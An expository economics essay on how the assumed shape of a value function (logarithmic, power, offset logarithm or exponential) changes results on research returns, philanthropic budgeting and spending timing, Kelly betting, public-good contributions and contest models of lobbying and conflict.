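1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58.

The number of improvements grows logarithmically for every continuous distribution, but the distribution affects their size. With an exponential distribution, a new record beats the old one by the same amount on average, however good the old one was, so returns are logarithmic. With a Pareto distribution, it beats the old one by the same percentage on average, so returns follow a power. Kortum shows that only these distributions have these properties.

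Kortum wanted to explain why American research employment had grown so much while domestic patenting stayed roughly flat and productivity kept rising. If each patent sets a new record, a constant flow of patents requires ever more research. Steady productivity growth then requires each patent to be a constant percentage improvement on average, which implies a Pareto tail. Kortum notes that estimates of the resulting exponent, 1/α, are generally below 0.1. The published version, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), gives the same basic account.

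Jones doubts that the flow of patents really is constant. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but by 2019 the figure was 186,000, and the US patent office granted 390,000 in total. Jones proposes that ideas have a thin tail and that researchers combine ingredients into recipes. With N ingredients there are 2^N possible recipes, so under an exponential tail the best has a quality of about

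s·ln(2^N) = 0.69·s·N.

In this model, returns are logarithmic in the number of recipes and linear in the number of ingredients. Each improvement is small, so steady growth requires improvements to arrive at an increasing rate, as the recent patent figures suggest.

The patent evidence is suggestive at best. Patents are only indirect evidence about the tail of a distribution of ideas, and Jones acknowledges that changes in the law may have altered what counts as a patent. A separate count of "breakthrough" patents, based on their text, was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002. Jones also finds that patenting grew between 1950 and 1990 in 121 of 129 technology classes, which is harder to attribute to the later legal changes.

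In a model of investment, what the money buys matters just as much. If every test costs the same, n is proportional to investment and the results in the table carry over. If the firm pays for ingredients and can evaluate all their combinations at no extra cost, the exponential tail gives linear returns. The measure of value matters too, because the logarithm of a Pareto quantity has an exponential distribution. If design quality has a Pareto tail and the value to customers is the logarithm of quality, the firm's returns are logarithmic even though quality grows as a power.

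### Averaging over unequal tasks

Repeated attempts at a single task behave differently from repeated attempts at a collection of tasks. If each attempt at a single task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1−p)^n, which falls exponentially with n. With p = 0.5, the chance that nine attempts all fail is about 0.2 per cent.

Now suppose that p is spread uniformly between 0 and 1 across a collection of tasks. The average chance of failure after n attempts is 1/(n+1), so after nine attempts 10 per cent of the tasks remain unsolved. After n attempts, almost every task with p well above 1/n is solved, and the remaining failures come mostly from tasks with p below about 1/n. The average can therefore fall only as fast as the share of tasks with such low p shrinks as n grows.

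Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove in general that average failure eventually falls as n^(−b) if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The converse holds under mild conditions. They tested this on records of Pythia, a family of language models, attempting each of 128 mathematics problems many times. Average failure followed a power law even though failure on each problem fell exponentially. The success rates on a single attempt clustered near zero as the theory requires, and the exponent calculated from them closely matched the one fitted directly to the average.

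Under this kind of power law, the average success rate is about 1 − A·n^(−b) for some constant A, and it can never exceed 1. Its marginal value is proportional to n^(−b−1), so σ is 1 + b, and returns diminish faster than under a logarithm. A modeller who reads that performance "follows a power law with exponent 0.3" and writes v(a) = a^0.3 gets a σ of 0.7 when it should be 1.3. The modeller has also replaced a bounded function with one that grows without limit.

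*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) describes a learner who meets situations at random and masters each one the first time it comes up. If there are K equally common situations, the chance that the next one is unfamiliar after n encounters falls exponentially, as e^(−n/K). If the frequency of the jth most common situation is instead proportional to 1/j^(1+g), with g above 0, the chance falls as a power of n, n^(−g/(1+g)).

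When g = 1, the learner has mastered about 13 situations after 100 encounters, and the next encounter presents an unfamiliar situation about 7 per cent of the time. After 10,000 encounters, the learner has mastered 138 situations, and the chance of an unfamiliar one is 0.7 per cent. The number of situations mastered grows without limit as the square root of n, and has a σ of 0.5. The share of encounters that the learner can handle approaches 1, and has a σ of 1.5. A firm that sells a separate product for each situation might care about the number of situations mastered, while one that answers customers' questions would probably care about the share of encounters it can handle.

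The error can follow a power law even when the frequencies don't. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) shows that if the frequencies fall exponentially along an infinite list of situations, the error still falls roughly as 1/n. Most experiments find a slower decline, so the result does little to explain the observed exponents, but it does show that a power-law curve is weak evidence about the underlying distribution of frequencies.

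Psychologists have debated a similar problem for decades. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) mentions arguments that individual people improve exponentially although their average looks like a power law. Novikov shows that if each person's remaining error after time t is e^(−rt), and the learning rates r follow a gamma distribution with shape g and scale s, the average error is exactly (1 + st)^(−g). Differences between learners can therefore produce the same curve as differences between situations, and Novikov concludes that one cannot infer the cause from the curve alone. Schaeffer and colleagues could infer more because they had a separate record for every problem.

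An average of exponential curves can also look logarithmic. This happens if the tasks' chances of success per attempt are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, from one in a million to 1, much like the difficulties in Cotton-Barratt's field. The average success rate is then about 21 per cent after 10 attempts, 38 per cent after 100, 54 per cent after 1,000 and 71 per cent after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 17 percentage points until the number of attempts approaches a million, when few unsolved tasks remain and the curve flattens.

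## How much does the form change where and when resources are invested?

Suppose that a project's marginal value is k·a^(−σ), that each unit of investment costs 1, and that the firm receives m for each unit of value the project produces. The firm invests until

m·k·a^(−σ) = 1,

which gives

a = (m·k)^(1/σ).

Multiplying the reward m by some factor therefore multiplies investment by that factor raised to the power 1/σ. Under the logarithm, 1/σ is 1, so a 10 per cent rise in the reward increases investment by 10 per cent. Under a^0.75, 1/σ is 4, so the same rise increases investment by 46 per cent, because 1.1^4 is about 1.46. The increase is larger under a^0.75 because marginal value falls more slowly, so it takes more extra investment to bring it back down to the cost. The scale parameter k changes the level of investment but not these percentages.

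The same error in σ changes the predicted response more when σ is low. Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.30 reduces the response from 46 to 37 per cent, while raising it from 1 to 1.05 reduces the response only from 10 to 9.5 per cent.

The offset logarithm behaves much like the logarithm unless investment is small. Under θ·ln(1+a), the firm invests m·θ − 1. A 10 per cent rise in the reward increases investment from 19 units to 21 when θ = 20, but more than doubles it, from 0.1 to 0.21, when θ = 1.1.

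### Dividing a fixed budget

Now suppose that a planner has a fixed budget to divide between two laboratories with the same value function, and that results from the first count twice as much. The best division makes the last unit equally valuable in both places:

2·k·a₁^(−σ) = k·a₂^(−σ), so a₁/a₂ = 2^(1/σ).

The first laboratory gets twice as much money as the second under the logarithm, four times as much under the square root and sixteen times as much under a^0.75.

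Although these divisions are very different, using the wrong one may cause only a small loss. If returns really follow a^0.75 and the planner divides the money 2:1, the loss is equivalent to cutting the budget by about 8 per cent. If returns are logarithmic and the planner divides the money 16:1, the loss is larger, equivalent to a 29 per cent cut, because the second laboratory gets so little. In this example, a planner who is unsure of the form has a reason to stay closer to 2:1.

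The answer also depends on what it means for one laboratory to be twice as effective. It may produce twice the value from the same money, as above, or it may need only half the money for the same value, perhaps because its experiments are cheaper. In the second case, each unit of money does the work of two, so the value function is v(2a). Under the logarithm,

ln(2a) = ln 2 + ln a.

Suppose two laboratories with equally weighted value functions share a budget, and the cost of experiments halves at one of them, so that an amount a now buys twice as many. Under a logarithmic function, log(2a) = log 2 + log a. The laboratory's value rises by a constant and its marginal value of money does not change, so the best division is still equal. Under a power function with 0 < β < 1, (2a)^β = 2^β·a^β, so cheaper experiments have the same effect as a higher weight on that laboratory, and the best division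 gives it more money.

| Value function | σ | First laboratory's results count double | First laboratory's money goes twice as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/a | 2 | 1.41 : 1 | 0.71 : 1 |
| ln a | 1 | 2 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| a^0.5 | 0.5 | 4 : 1 | 2 : 1 |
| a^0.75 | 0.25 | 16 : 1 | 8 : 1 |

With σ = 2, the planner gives less money to the laboratory with cheaper experiments, because that laboratory soon reaches the point where further work adds little.

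### A funder with two kinds of grant

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds charities that GiveWell recommends, as well as research and advocacy. Its σ of 0.375 for GiveWell's charities implies that doubling their funding reduces marginal value by 23 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under a logarithm. The least cost-effective programmes that GiveWell supported had been about ten times as cost-effective as giving cash to very poor people. If nothing else changed, doubling funding would lower that multiple to about 7.7 with σ = 0.375 and to 5 with a logarithm. Open Philanthropy used the multiple as a guide to the minimum standard for its other health and development grants, so the choice of σ could affect which of those it made.

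Open Philanthropy expected returns to research and advocacy to be closer to logarithmic, because such work depends more on people than on supplies that a charity can buy in larger quantities. It concluded that a growing share of its money should go to GiveWell's charities as its total resources rose. For example, suppose that 10 per cent of a budget goes to work with σ = 0.375 and the rest to work with logarithmic returns. If the budget doubles, the best share for the first kind rises to about 22 per cent. If both kinds had the same σ, the share would stay at 10 per cent.

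The shape of the curve was one influence among several on how much Open Philanthropy gave to GiveWell's recommendations, and probably not the largest. In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Berger (2021) announced that Open Philanthropy would give $300 million that year, up from $100 million the year before. Besides the shape of the curve, Berger cited growth in the funder's assets, newly found opportunities and a higher value placed on saving lives. Open Philanthropy later reduced its annual support to $100 million again, after raising its minimum standard (*Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations*).

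Open Philanthropy applies a different curve to the people its grants help. It assumes the utility of income is logarithmic, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income. With a σ of 1.59, which GiveWell sometimes uses, the dollar would be worth about 1,500 times as much. Programmes for the very poorest people would then look far better than programmes for slightly less poor people.

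### Spending now or later

A funder can also move money between years. Suppose that savings earn a return r and that the funder discounts future value at a rate ρ, both continuously compounded. A unit saved for t years grows to e^(rt), and value produced then counts for e^(−ρt) as much as value produced today. Under the best plan, the funder cannot gain by moving a unit from one year to another, so

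e^((r−ρ)t)·c(t)^(−σ)

must be the same at every date, where c(t) is spending. Spending must therefore grow at the rate (r − ρ)/σ. If the funder spends a constant fraction s of the fund each year, the fund and the spending both grow at r − s. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

s = (ρ − (1−σ)·r)/σ.

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* traces this result to Frank Ramsey's work of 1928 and credits Philip Trammell with the version for philanthropists. With ρ at 5 per cent, a rise in the return from 4 to 8 per cent has these effects:

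| σ | Yearly spending at r = 4% | Yearly spending at r = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% of the fund | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 6.5% |

With a higher return, money saved now buys more in later years. Under the logarithm, this does not change how the funder divides the fund between now and later. With σ = 0.5, the funder saves more to take advantage of the return. With σ = 2, the funder spends more now, because it can provide for later years with less saving.

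For a^0.75, the formula gives 8 per cent at the lower return and minus 4 per cent at the higher one. The negative figure means no best plan exists, because the funder could always improve on a plan by waiting longer. This happens whenever r exceeds ρ/(1 − σ), which is 6.7 per cent here. A modeller could notice the problem from the negative figure, whereas the logarithm would give a plausible 5 per cent at any return.

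The formula is equivalent to s = r + (ρ − r)/σ, so the funder's existing reason to hurry or wait has a larger effect when returns diminish more slowly. A lower σ means faster spending if ρ is above r and slower spending if ρ is below r.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, found that a lower σ meant faster spending in a more detailed model. They modeled funders who want to increase the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, turns out well. Yearly spending x adds to a stock of safety research in proportion to x^0.3 and to a stock of influence over AI developers in proportion to x^0.2. When they raised the exponents to 0.45 and 0.3, the best plan was to spend faster, and when they lowered them to 0.15 and 0.1, it was to spend more slowly. This makes sense if the reasons to spend early,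 such as the chance that AGI arrives soon and the rising price of influence, outweigh the return on savings.

They did not test a logarithmic version, and other assumptions changed the results a lot. For a problem of medium difficulty, the recommended rate for 2022–2030 was about 30 per cent of the fund a year if the median forecast for AGI was 2030, and about 10 per cent if it was 2050.

The value of the whole fund in this model is neither logarithmic nor a power law, even though each year's spending follows a power. The probability of success is an S-shaped function of research and influence. Increasing the starting fund from $400 million to $4 billion raises the model's measure of success from 0.09 to 0.32, and increasing it again to $40 billion raises the measure to 0.67. The second tenfold increase adds more than the first, so returns are not logarithmic over this range. Richer funders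 should spend a larger fraction each year, whereas the formula for s gives the same fraction for a fund of any size.

### Choosing a single date

The form can matter even more when a donor plans one gift and has to choose when to make it. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a gift to people whose consumption is growing. With logarithmic utility, a gift of s to people who consume y adds

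ln(1 + s/y).

If the donor's savings grow faster than the recipients' consumption, s/y rises every year, and so does the benefit. Under this model, the donor should therefore wait indefinitely.

The author later replied to a comment by reworking the model with GiveWell's σ of 1.59. The model has an optimal date for the gift when σ is above 1, because utility then has an upper limit. No gift, however large, can raise the recipients' utility above that limit, and they move closer to it even without the gift as their consumption grows.

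Suppose that savings grow at 5 per cent a year and consumption at 2 per cent, and that a gift made now would be worth a tenth of a year's consumption. With σ = 1.59, the donor should wait about 106 years, until the gift is worth 2.4 times a year's consumption. Such a long wait is hardly practical, but it is very different from waiting forever. Both results assume that the donor does not discount the future and that there is no risk of losing the money. A modest chance of losing it each year could easily matter more than σ.

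### How much to stake on a gamble

Investments often have uncertain results, and σ then determines how much risk to take. Suppose that a gambler can repeatedly bet a fraction f of their wealth at even money and wins 60 per cent of the time. After one bet, wealth is 1 + f times its old level with probability 0.6 and 1 − f times with probability 0.4. Choosing f amounts to dividing wealth between the two outcomes, which have weights of 60 and 40, so the rule for budgets applies:

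(1 + f)/(1 − f) = 1.5^(1/σ).

The best stake is 20 per cent of wealth under the logarithm, about 38 per cent under the square root, 67 per cent under a^0.75 and 10 per cent for σ = 2.

Under logarithmic utility, the best stake is given by the Kelly rule, which John Kelly worked out in 1956. For even-money bets won with probability p, the stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of wealth (*A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game*). In continuous time, where wealth changes in many tiny steps, the best stake under any isoelastic utility is a fixed multiple of Kelly's (Hakobyan and Lototsky, *Optimal Betting*, 2025). The multiple is 1/σ, according to the formulas in *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013). An investor with σ = 2 therefore bets half the Kelly stake, and an investor with square-root utility (σ = 1/2) bets double.

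A gambler with logarithmic utility who divides all their money among the horses in a race should bet in proportion to each horse's chance of winning, whatever the odds. *Conditional Rényi Divergences and Horse Betting* derives this as one case of a rule for the whole power family. The odds multiply the money on a horse, so they leave logarithmic shares unchanged for the same reason that cheaper experiments do. Suppose two horses have chances of 60 and 40 per cent, and each pays double. A gambler with square-root utility puts 69 per cent of their money on the favourite. If the favourite pays triple instead, this share rises to 77 per cent, while a gambler with logarithmic utility still bets 60 per cent on it.

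The Kelly rule is popular because it maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth. A gambler who makes the 60 per cent bet a hundred times, staking 20 per cent of current wealth each time, has 7.5 times their starting wealth in the median case of 60 wins. With the same number of wins, staking 38 per cent leaves 1.1 times the starting wealth, and staking 67 per cent leaves about a millionth of it.

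Even the Kelly stake is risky. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes a simulation in which a gambler starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14 per cent. Ziemba reports the results of 1,000 runs for the Kelly stake and for half of it:

| | Kelly stake | Half the Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | 18 | 145 |
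| Median final wealth | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Highest final wealth | 483,883 | 111,770 |
| Runs that ended above 1,000 | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Runs that ended above 100,000 | 16.6% | 0.1% |

### Samuelson's objection

The Kelly rule maximises expected logarithmic utility. The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that a longer series of bets does not make the rule best for people with other preferences (e.g. Samuelson, 1979).

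The 60 per cent bet confirms this. For a gambler with square-root utility, a hundred bets at the 38 per cent stake are as good as multiplying their wealth by 50 for certain, while a hundred at the Kelly stake are only as good as multiplying it by 20. With two hundred bets, the figures are about 2,550 and 390, so the gap widens as the series gets longer.

In an example from Samuelson that Ziemba discusses, an asset turns each dollar into either 4 dollars or 25 cents, with equal chances. An investor with square-root utility puts all their wealth into it, one with logarithmic utility puts in half, and one with σ = 2 puts in two ninths. For the first investor, a gain and a loss cancel exactly, so median wealth never grows. That investor's wealth will eventually fall below any given positive level but never reach zero, so Ziemba's statement that the investor will eventually go bankrupt is a little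 too strong.

Harry Markowitz, one of the founders of portfolio theory, replied in defense of the Kelly rule that if two investors keep to fixed strategies, the one with the higher expected growth rate will, with probability 1, eventually be richer and stay richer. Ziemba quotes Markowitz as explaining that Samuelson is right if people value final wealth in the same way however long the game lasts, but that if they care about the growth rate they achieve, the Kelly rule becomes the best one as the game gets longer.

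*Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* adds that Samuelson's counterexamples depend on events whose probability shrinks towards zero over time. In the 60 per cent bet, more than half of the square-root gambler's expected utility over a hundred bets comes from series with at least 69 wins, which have a chance of about 4 per cent. Over a thousand bets, about half comes from series with at least 692 wins, which have a chance of roughly one in a billion and multiply the gambler's wealth by about 10^33 or more. Samuelson's mathematics is correct, but for long series of bets the square-root gambler's case for the larger stake depends on winnings that no casino or economy could pay.

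*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* cites an argument by John Wentworth that reaches the Kelly rule without assuming logarithmic utility, by maximising the median or any other fixed percentile of final wealth. In the example with a hundred bets, maximising the median gives exactly the Kelly stake, but other percentiles give stakes that approach it only as the number of bets grows. To maximise the tenth percentile, a gambler would stake 8 per cent on each of a hundred bets, or about 19 per cent on each of ten thousand.

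All these defences of the logarithm depend on compounding. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* treats Bernoulli's logarithm as the growth rate of wealth when each gain or loss multiplies what the gambler already has. The square root has no such interpretation. A firm that reinvests its profits every year is in a similar position, so it has some reason to evaluate its total wealth with a logarithm. But v(a), the value that one project produces from an investment of a, describes a single round. Whether a second factory adds as much output as the first depends on the factories, and the growth argument gives no reason to expect v(a) to be logarithmic.

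## How much does the form change predictions about cooperation and conflict?

The calculations so far involved a single decision-maker, such as a firm, a funder or a gambler. When several people pay for something they all use, each has a reason to let the others pay. The form of the value function then determines how far their spending falls short of what would be best for the group.

### Paying for something shared

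Suppose that n people can contribute to a public good, which benefits everyone in the group whoever pays for it. If G is the total and a person contributes a, that person's net gain is

v(G) − a.

Each person compares the cost of another unit, 1, with their own benefit from it, v'(G). In a Nash equilibrium nobody can gain by changing only their own contribution, so contributions stop when v'(G) = 1. With a marginal value of k·G^(−σ), the total is

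G = k^(1/σ).

The number of people does not appear in this formula, so ten people together contribute no more than one of them would alone.

For the group as a whole, another unit brings n benefits and still costs only 1. The efficient total therefore satisfies n·v'(G) = 1, which gives

G = (n·k)^(1/σ).

The efficient total is n^(1/σ) times the Nash total. This ratio does not depend on the scale parameter k, and group size has the same effect on it as a higher reward had for a single firm.

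| Value function | σ | 2 people | 10 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/G | 2 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 |
| ln G | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| G^0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| G^0.75 | 0.25 | 16 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, call it conventional wisdom that free-riding gets worse as a group grows. It does get worse in every row of the table, but how much worse varies enormously from row to row.

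The choice of form also makes free-riding hard to measure. Suppose ten firms together spend $1 million on a shared testing laboratory, and a researcher assumes that they are in a Nash equilibrium. The efficient budget is then $10 million with a logarithmic value function, $100 million with a square root and $10 billion with G^0.75. The researcher observes only the $1 million, not the efficient budget, so the estimated amount of free-riding comes almost entirely from the assumed form.

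In equilibrium, the next dollar is worth one dollar to each firm, and so ten dollars to the group, under both forms and whatever σ is. If the firms doubled their spending, the next dollar would still be worth $5 to the group under the logarithm and $8.41 under G^0.75. The forms differ on how far spending should rise, but a modest increase is clearly worthwhile under either.

Free-riding also looks different if the researcher measures lost value instead of missing contributions. With ten people and a square-root value function, the Nash equilibrium yields 19 per cent of the greatest possible net gain to the group. With G^0.75 it yields only 0.4 per cent. With 20·ln(1+G), the offset logarithm at the scale Pant and Yu use, people contribute 19 units when 199 would be best, but they get 67 per cent of the possible gain because the first few units are worth much more than the missing ones.

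The same difficulty affects estimates of how much people care about each other. Suppose that each of two partners weights the other's net gain by w, similar to the setup in Pant and Yu's model. Contributions now stop when (1 + w)·v'(G) = 1, so the total is (1 + w)^(1/σ) times the selfish total. If the observed total is twice the selfish total, then w = 2^σ − 1. Under the logarithm w is 1, so each partner must care about the other's gain as much as their own. Under the square root w is only 0.41, and under G^0.75 it is 0.19.

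### When nobody contributes

The isoelastic functions in the table all have infinite slope at zero, so someone always contributes. With the offset logarithm, total contributions can be zero if θ is no greater than the unit cost, just as a single firm can invest nothing.

If ten people each value the good at 0.8·ln(1+G), the Nash total is zero, but the group would do best with a total of 7, because 10 × 0.8/(1+7) = 1. With 0.8·√G instead, marginal value is 0.4/√G, so the Nash total is 0.16 and the efficient total is 16. Whether the model predicts that people contribute too little or nothing at all depends on the shape of the curve below a fifth of a unit, where a modeller is unlikely to have any data.

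The two forms differ more clearly in how contributions respond to a subsidy. If a government pays 10 per cent of every contribution, a unit costs the contributor 0.9. Under the offset logarithm, the marginal value at zero contributions is only 0.8, so the total stays at zero until the subsidy exceeds 20 per cent. Under the square root, the 10 per cent subsidy raises contributions by 23 per cent.

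An infinite slope at zero rules out a zero total but does not guarantee that everyone contributes. Suppose one partner values the good at 2·√G and the other at √G. The first contributes 1 unit. At that total, the second partner's marginal value is only 0.5 per unit, so the second contributes nothing. The slope at zero does not affect this decision because the total is already above zero.

The guarantee holds for each person only when value comes solely from that person's own contribution. If each partner gets 0.8·√a from their own contribution a, each contributes 0.16, whatever the other does. A modeller who wants everyone to take part therefore has to check both the slope and how contributions combine.

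### Competing for a prize

In a contest, one side's effort reduces the other's chance of winning. Economists use contest models for lobbying, lawsuits, patent races and wars, and the usual version comes from Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying. If two sides make efforts x and y, the first wins with probability

x^r / (x^r + y^r).

The exponent r determines how strongly the outcome depends on effort. A side that makes twice its rival's effort wins two thirds of the time when r = 1 and four fifths of the time when r = 2.

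Suppose that the prize is worth V to each side and effort costs 1 per unit. The first side chooses x to maximise V times its chance of winning, minus x. The best x satisfies

V · r·x^(r−1)·y^r / (x^r + y^r)² = 1.

The two sides are identical, so we can look for an equilibrium with x = y. The fraction then reduces to r/(4x), and

x = r·V/4.

For a prize of 100, each side spends 12.5 if r = 0.5 and 25 if r = 1. In the second case, the two sides together spend half the prize. The formula fails when r is above 2, because each side would spend more than half the prize for an even chance of winning it and would do better to stay out. *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* (Cornes and Hartley, 2001) shows that no equilibrium with definite effort levels exists when r is above 2.

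### Why the rival form is an exponential

Tullock's formula is a case of a more general rule, in which a function f converts each side's effort into influence and each side's probability of winning is its share of total influence. Skaperdas (1996) derived this rule from a set of conditions in *Contest success functions*. The most important condition is that the result between two contestants does not depend on anyone else's effort.

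Determining f requires a further condition. Suppose that the chances stay the same when both sides multiply their efforts by t, as when two armies both double in size. Then f(tx)/f(ty) equals f(x)/f(y), so multiplying effort by t multiplies influence by the same factor whatever the starting effort. As with value functions, only a power function has this property, so f(x) is proportional to x^r.

Now suppose instead that the chances stay the same when both sides *add* the same amount to their efforts. Adding a given amount must then always multiply influence by the same factor, which makes f an exponential, e^(λx). The first side's chance of winning becomes

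1 / (1 + e^(λ(y−x))),

which depends only on the difference between the efforts. The parameter λ measures how much each unit of difference matters.

In a contest, the usual alternative to a power function is an exponential rather than a logarithm. The logarithm appears in the log odds of winning, which are r·ln x − r·ln y under the ratio form and λx − λy under the difference form. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya note in *Contest Functions* that the two forms are the same up to a logarithmic change of effort. Applying an isoelastic function to effort before taking the difference gives the difference form when σ = 0 and the ratio form when σ = 1. Hwang (2009), in *Contest Success Functions*, also proposed a single family with these two forms as limiting cases.

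Under the difference form with λ = 0.04, the side that makes the greater effort wins 60 per cent of the time, whether the efforts are 20 against 10 or 1,010 against 1,000. Under the ratio form with r = 1, it wins 67 per cent of the time in the first case and just over 50 per cent in the second. If the efforts are 2,000 against 1,000, its chance is still 67 per cent under the ratio form, but its victory is practically certain under the difference form.

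Whether the ratio or the difference form is more sensible depends on how luck affects performance. Jia and colleagues describe derivations in which the side with the better performance wins. The ratio form follows if performance is effort multiplied by luck and luck has a suitable distribution, while the difference form follows if luck is added to effort and has another distribution. The ratio form is especially simple to justify for research competitions. If two firms test x and y designs drawn at random from the same distribution, each design is equally likely to be the best, so the first firm wins with probability x/(x+y). The tail of the distribution, which determined whether the value of the best design grew as a logarithm or a power, doesn't affect either firm's chance of winning.

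The case for x^r needs both scale invariance and the rule about shares of influence, because difference forms can also be scale-invariant. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016) derive a family of difference forms from a different condition on how contestants compare in pairs, in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*. *New contest success functions* (2014) characterises an intermediate family, which satisfies a mixture of the multiplying and adding conditions.

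### Peace and surrender

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected that the ratio form rules out peace. If neither side makes any effort, each has an even chance of the prize. The smallest effort by one side would then raise its chance to 100 per cent, so one side will always make some effort. The form also rules out one-sided surrender. If one side makes no effort, the other wins with any effort at all, so it wants to cut its effort to almost nothing, and the first side then wants to fight again.

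Under the difference form, the first unit of effort against an inactive rival is worth λV/4. Each unit costs 1, so peace is an equilibrium if λV is at most 4. In Hirshleifer's first example, λ is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 to both sides, so λV is exactly 4. Neither side fights, and each expects to receive 50. Under the ratio form with r = 1, each would spend 25 and expect a net gain of 25.

The table adds two cases. The figures for the ratio form come from the same kind of calculation as before, with a separate valuation for each side.

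| Value of the prize to each side | Efforts, ratio form (r = 1) | Efforts, difference form (λ = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 25 and 25 | 0 and 0 |
| 400 and 100 | 64 and 16 | 65.8 and 0 |
| 200 and 200 | 50 and 50 | Both sides randomise |

In the second row, the stronger side makes nearly the same effort under both forms, so data on that side alone would hardly distinguish them, but the weaker side fights under one form and surrenders under the other. If it surrenders, it still has a 6.7 per cent chance of winning the prize, or gets that share of it if the sides divide it. Hirshleifer thought this realistic, because a victor rarely finds and seizes everything.

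Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, worked out the cases in which Hirshleifer's model has no equilibrium where each side chooses a fixed effort. Peace occurs exactly when neither side's valuation exceeds a threshold, which is 100 in this example. When both valuations exceed it, one possible outcome is what Ewerhart calls insurgency, in which the stronger side keeps up a constant effort while the weaker side usually either does nothing or attacks with greater strength. If the valuations are close enough, both sides randomise their efforts, which Ewerhart calls war. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, find that with high or intermediate levels of noise, at most one contestant is active, however many there are.

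Peace is also possible under other forms, provided that a side with no effort still has some influence, as it does under the exponential because e^0 is 1. If f(x) = 1 + x, the first unit of effort against an inactive rival is worth V/4, so peace is an equilibrium for any prize worth 4 or less. The offset logarithm ln(1+x) has a finite slope at zero but gives an inactive side no influence, so it rules out peace just as the power does. The level of f at zero therefore matters first in a contest, unlike in a public good, where the slope at zero decides whether anyone takes part.

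In his other argument, Hirshleifer suggested that additional troops in a battle should matter more and more until a side draws level with its enemy, and less and less after that. The difference form behaves this way. Under the ratio form with r = 2, the gains from extra troops start to shrink when a side has only 58 per cent of the enemy's strength. Ewerhart proves that no smooth, scale-invariant form that treats the two sides alike can have its turning point at equal strength. Anyone convinced by Hirshleifer's account should therefore give up scale invariance for battles or accept a curve with a kink.

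### Contests with many entrants

When the number of contestants is large, each makes a small effort, and the behaviour of f near zero becomes important again. With n identical contestants, the share of the prize that they spend in total is

((n−1)/n) · ε,

where ε is the percentage rise in influence from one per cent more effort. For a power x^r, ε is always r. For ln(1+x), ε is well below 1 at large efforts but rises towards 1 as effort falls to zero. The results for a prize worth 100 are as follows.

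| Number of contestants | Share of prize spent, f = √x | Share of prize spent, f = ln(1+x) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 19% |
| 10 | 45% | 44% |
| 100 | 50% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 95% |

The choice of form appears to make no difference in contests with ten entrants, but with a thousand entrants, lobbying wastes half the prize under one form and nearly all of it under the other.

Cornes and Hartley prove a general result: if influence has diminishing returns and a finite slope at zero, identical contestants together spend nearly the whole prize when there are enough of them. With x^r and r below 1, they never spend more than a fraction r of it. This form had appealed partly because it seemed to explain why real lobbyists spend less than the prizes are worth. Cornes and Hartley attribute the lower spending to the infinite slope of x^r at zero rather than to diminishing returns, and they find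 an infinite slope economically implausible. They suggest using (x + c)^r − c^r instead, with a positive constant c, which has diminishing returns and a finite slope at zero, much like the offset logarithm.

The slope also determines who competes. If influence is proportional to effort, five strong contestants are enough to drive out any number of rivals whose effort is 80 per cent as effective. If influence is the square root of effort, every one of those rivals still makes at least a little effort. A regulator predicting how many lobbyists will be active would therefore get very different answers from the two models.

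### Directions and magnitudes

Under any form with diminishing marginal value, people contribute too little to a public good, provided that the efficient total is above zero. Each person stops contributing when a unit's value to them falls to its cost, but the efficient total is reached only when a unit's combined value to everyone falls to its cost. The efficient total therefore rises with the size of the group, while the Nash total does not. Calculating the size of the shortfall requires a specific form, because it depends on how quickly marginal value falls between the two totals.

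Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, looked for results of this sort in a broad family of contests where effort improves the distribution of a contestant's performance and the best performance wins. The family includes Tullock's contest and standard tournaments in which luck adds to effort. Several predictions hold across the family when there are two contestants subject to the same kind of luck. If the weaker contestant comes to value the prize less, both make less effort. If the stronger one comes to value it more, the gap between their efforts grows.

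In the ratio form with r = 1, each side spends 25 when both value the prize at 100. If one side's valuation falls to 50, that side spends 11 and the other spends 22. If its valuation instead rises to 400, it spends 64 and the other spends 16. Both changes make the contest less equal, but total effort falls from 50 to 33 in the first case and rises to 80 in the second. Kirkegaard notes that the shared results give the direction of changes but not their size, and that greater inequality does not consistently raise or lower total effort.

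Even an effect whose direction is otherwise reliable can disappear once one side drops out. In the contest with valuations of 400 and 100, suppose the weaker side's valuation falls to 50. Under the ratio form, the stronger side cuts its effort from 64 to 40. Under Hirshleifer's difference form, the stronger side continues to spend 65.8 because the weaker side had already dropped out.

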